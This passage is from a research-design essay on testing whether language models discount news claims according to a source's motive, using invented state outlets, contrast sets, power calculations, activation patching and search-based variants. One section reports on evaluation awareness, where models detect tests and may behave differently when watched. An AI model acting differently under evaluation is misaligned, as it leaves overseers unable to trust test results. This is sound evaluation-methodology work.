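In separate conversations, the researcher asks the model who controls each outlet, how reliable the outlet is, and which outcome its controllers want people to believe. Wu and colleagues similarly collected ratings of trust, incentives and influence in separate sessions. If the model cannot identify the preferred outcome, it lacks information it needs to weigh the motive. If it identifies the outcome correctly but has a motive score of 0, it has that information but does not apply it.

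Averages can hide inconsistency, so each scenario also needs its own score. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) groups slightly different versions of one example into a "contrast set" and gives a model credit only if it gets every version right.

A model would pass a scenario if the label and the paraphrase each reduced the weight it gave a boast, the research decoy reduced that weight less than the label did, and the model gave the admission more weight than the boast. If these four comparisons were independent, a model that got each one right half the time by luck would pass 6% of scenarios, and a model that got each one right 90% of the time would pass 66%.

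### A worked example

Suppose a model produced the following average weights, which are all invented. For the newspapers, a "boast" is a report that favours the newspaper's own country.

| Description of the outlet | Boast | Neutral claim | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-owned newspaper | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| "State propaganda outlet" | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
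| Newspaper that studies propaganda | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Newspaper cleared of publishing propaganda | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| "State propaganda outlet", right about 18 of 20 victories | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Evidence only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The label reduces the weight of a boast from 2.2 to 0.4, so the model does not ignore it. The newspaper's boast would raise a 50% belief to 90%, and the state outlet's to only 60%. The word "propaganda" itself has little effect, because the paraphrase without it reduces the weight almost as much, and the boast of the newspaper that studies propaganda loses almost no weight.

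Uniform distrust of state outlets doesn't fit either, because the state outlet's admissions and rainfall reports keep most or all of their weight. The model also can't be applying a single reliability figure to a described outlet, since the same outlet gets 0.4 for a boast and 2.3 for an admission. The remaining hypothesis is that the model weights claims by the outlet's motive for making them. The good record raises the weight of boasts to 1.6, so the outlet's past accuracy also affects the weighting.

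The last row limits this conclusion. A source that is right in 12 of 20 reports has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, if its accuracy is the same for every claim. The logarithm of 1.5 is 0.4, which is the weight the model gave to all three claims. It apparently counted the outlet's correct reports but did not adjust for the fact that all the errors favoured Velmar. So the model can use a motive that is clear from a description but can't infer one from an outlet's behaviour.

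These weights can also be used to predict how the model should judge conflicting reports. If the state outlet boasts that Velmar has captured Ansk and the newspaper denies it, the total is 0.4 − 2.2 = −1.8, which makes the capture 14% likely. If the state outlet admits that Velmar has lost Ansk and the newspaper denies it, the total is 2.3 − 2.2 = 0.1, which makes the loss about as likely as not. A model that discounted everything from state outlets would favor the newspaper's account both times. If the model in the worked example did too, it would be using different rules for single reports and conflicting ones.

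### How many scenarios

Suppose that a model accepts a claim 50% of the time without the label and 40% of the time with it. The number of items needed to detect this difference, with different items in each group, is approximately:

items per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each group needs about 390 items.

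The test needs far fewer scenarios if each one appears both with and without the label. If the label changes 15% of answers from acceptance to rejection and 5% from rejection to acceptance, about 155 scenarios are enough. Testing whether the label affects boasts and admissions differently requires more. With separate items for each condition, detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects would take about 780 items in each of four groups.

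The test needs new scenarios rather than repeated prompts. When Guan's models, answering as themselves, rated statements by scientists and gurus, each set of 301 trials contained only four different prompts. Questions about the same outlet are also not fully independent. If 400 questions were split evenly across 20 outlets, a correlation of just 0.05 between answers about the same outlet would mean they provided about as much information as 205 independent questions.

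The main test might use 200 scenarios, each with its own pair of outlets. Seven descriptions, two outlets, three claims, two settings (a lone report or a conflict) and two answer orders make 168 prompts per scenario, or 33,600 per model. This is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues ran 24,000 per model. Researchers should choose the main comparisons before they see the results and correct for the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues did this for the 48 main comparisons in a follow-up experiment.

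### New outlets, topics and languages

All the outlets are new to the model, but a war between two states is a familiar setting for propaganda. The test should also include less familiar settings, such as a company's newsletter reporting on its factory's safety or a religious movement's newspaper reporting on its own finances. Someone who has not seen the first results should write these scenarios and the new paraphrases, because that makes it harder to choose wordings that happen to work.

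Translation can help show whether a model responds to the word "propaganda" or to what it implies. The usual Chinese word for propaganda, *xuanchuan*, can also mean publicity and isn't always negative. If a model discounts boasts less when the label is translated literally into Chinese, but just as much when a paraphrase of it is translated, the associations of the English word explain part of the English result.

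A test that compares languages has to use the same documents in each. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when AI systems cited a country's outlets, 16.7% of the citations were to state-controlled media for questions in the country's own language and 6.0% for questions in English. Russian prompts produced 5.3 times as many citations to Russian state media as English prompts did. These differences could come from the search results, from the models or from both. Testing each language with translations of the same invented reports removes the difference in search results.

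Researchers should report results for each language separately. *SWARM* found that no system for detecting Russian propaganda was consistently best across languages, so an average can hide a model's poor performance in one of them.

### The same test inside the model

For a model with public weights, activation patching can test whether who controls the outlet causes the model to treat boasts and admissions differently. In two prompts, a source labelled a state propaganda outlet reports that Velmar has captured Ansk. Velmar controls the outlet in one prompt, and Sorrin controls it in the other. The researcher copies the activations at the outlet's description from the Velmar prompt into the Sorrin prompt.

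The report in the Sorrin prompt is an admission, so the copied activations should make the model less confident that Velmar captured the town. If the report instead says that Velmar lost the town, the same patch should make the model more confident that Velmar did lose it. General distrust cannot explain these opposite effects, because the label is the same in both prompts.

At the earliest layers, this patch is nearly the same as changing the country's name in the text, so later layers are more informative. If patching the description stops working at a certain layer and patching the claim starts working there, the model has probably combined the two by that point.

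A patch needs controls because any disturbance might change an answer. Yang and Yeung replaced activations at the point in a model that determines its answer. Activations from a prompt with the opposite answer changed the model's answer 95% of the time, compared with 3% for activations from a prompt with the same answer. Deleting activations is a weaker test. In their experiments, removing the part they had identified reduced accuracy to about chance, but so did removing a random part of comparable size.

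### The same test with search

A chatbot that searches the web must also find the reports and learn what kind of outlet published them. Researchers can test this by giving the model a search tool that covers only their own collection of pages, so they don't have to put invented news on the public web.

In this version, nothing in the state outlet's article labels it as propaganda. A separate encyclopedia-style page describes who owns the outlet. The user asks whether Ansk has changed hands and doesn't mention sources. The researcher records whether the model finds the article, looks up the outlet and names the source, and how its answer changes.

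These records separate failures that look the same in the final answer. A model that never opens the ownership page cannot apply the information on it. If the model opens the page and still repeats the boast without qualification, the researcher can put both pages directly into the prompt. If the answer then improves, that suggests searching had distracted the model or buried the information.

Other versions could place copies of the boast on several sites, some crediting the original outlet and some not. The last test could use true and false claims from the same outlets on the real web. It would be more realistic, but the search results would change from day to day.

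### If the model notices the test

Invented countries make it easy to guess that a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that detecting a test can bias results in either direction. A model may behave better than usual because it detects the test, or worse because it treats the simulation as having no real consequences.

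Noticing a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in one can diverge substantially. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. But much of this research concerns safety, and a model might react differently in a test of media literacy.

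If awareness of being tested made a model equally cautious about all reports, it would cancel out of the motive score. But it would be a problem if the label "propaganda" made the test's purpose more obvious than the paraphrase did. Researchers can check this by comparing signs of awareness across the conditions. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a guide for scoring a model's written reasoning that separates hedged suspicion from confident recognition of a test.

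It would also help to ask a practical question, such as which army's permit an aid driver needs to enter Ansk, instead of asking whether a report is true. Some scenarios could use invented villages in real countries, which would look more natural but would bring back the model's existing opinions about those countries. If these scenarios and the entirely invented ones give the same pattern, neither the unnatural setting nor the model's existing opinions are likely to explain it.

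### Instructions that give away the aim

Telling a model to consider its sources can create the behaviour that the test is meant to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' follow-up, swapping the observers' records originally shifted Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 1.0 point. Restating the relevant facts, including the records, increased the shift to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source made almost no further difference, but adding a rule for weighing evidence increased the shift to 64.4 points. The smaller Qwen3.5 9B's shift stayed below 1 point throughout.

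The main version of the test should therefore describe the outlet once and give no advice about sources. A second version can add a rule for weighing evidence. Comparing the two would distinguish a model that cannot use that description from one that can but normally doesn't.

Each conversation should also contain only one scenario, because a series of near-identical ones, like Wu and colleagues' vignettes, makes it easy to see what is changing.

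### Disputed standards of reliability

Using invented outlets means researchers don't have to agree on a rating for RT or the BBC. They still have to assume that admissions deserve more weight than boasts, which is not always true. A government might admit a small defeat to hide a larger one, or exaggerate a threat to justify conscription. The scenarios should rule out such motives where possible, and the scoring should require the model only to rank the claims correctly by weight, not to give each an exact weight.

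The researcher could check that order by giving the same scenarios to people. Robinson and colleagues cite research in which people found scientific work less credible after learning that it had private funding, so people respond to motives. If most people did not trust an admission more than a boast in a scenario, the researcher should rewrite or drop that scenario.

Real outlets are harder to score. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that a source's credibility may depend on the claim, but that no large dataset rates sources by claim. The labels Li and colleagues use indicate state control, not accuracy. A list of state outlets would also miss much propaganda. *SWARM* found that ordinary media, which no blocklist would include, also spread propaganda narratives.

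A test with real outlets therefore needs its own set of checked claims. For each outlet, researchers would collect claims that favour its controllers, claims that embarrass them and claims on unrelated subjects, then have fact-checkers judge the claims without seeing who published them. Each outlet would then have three accuracy rates instead of one. Where fact-checkers disagreed about a claim, researchers could run the analysis with and without it.
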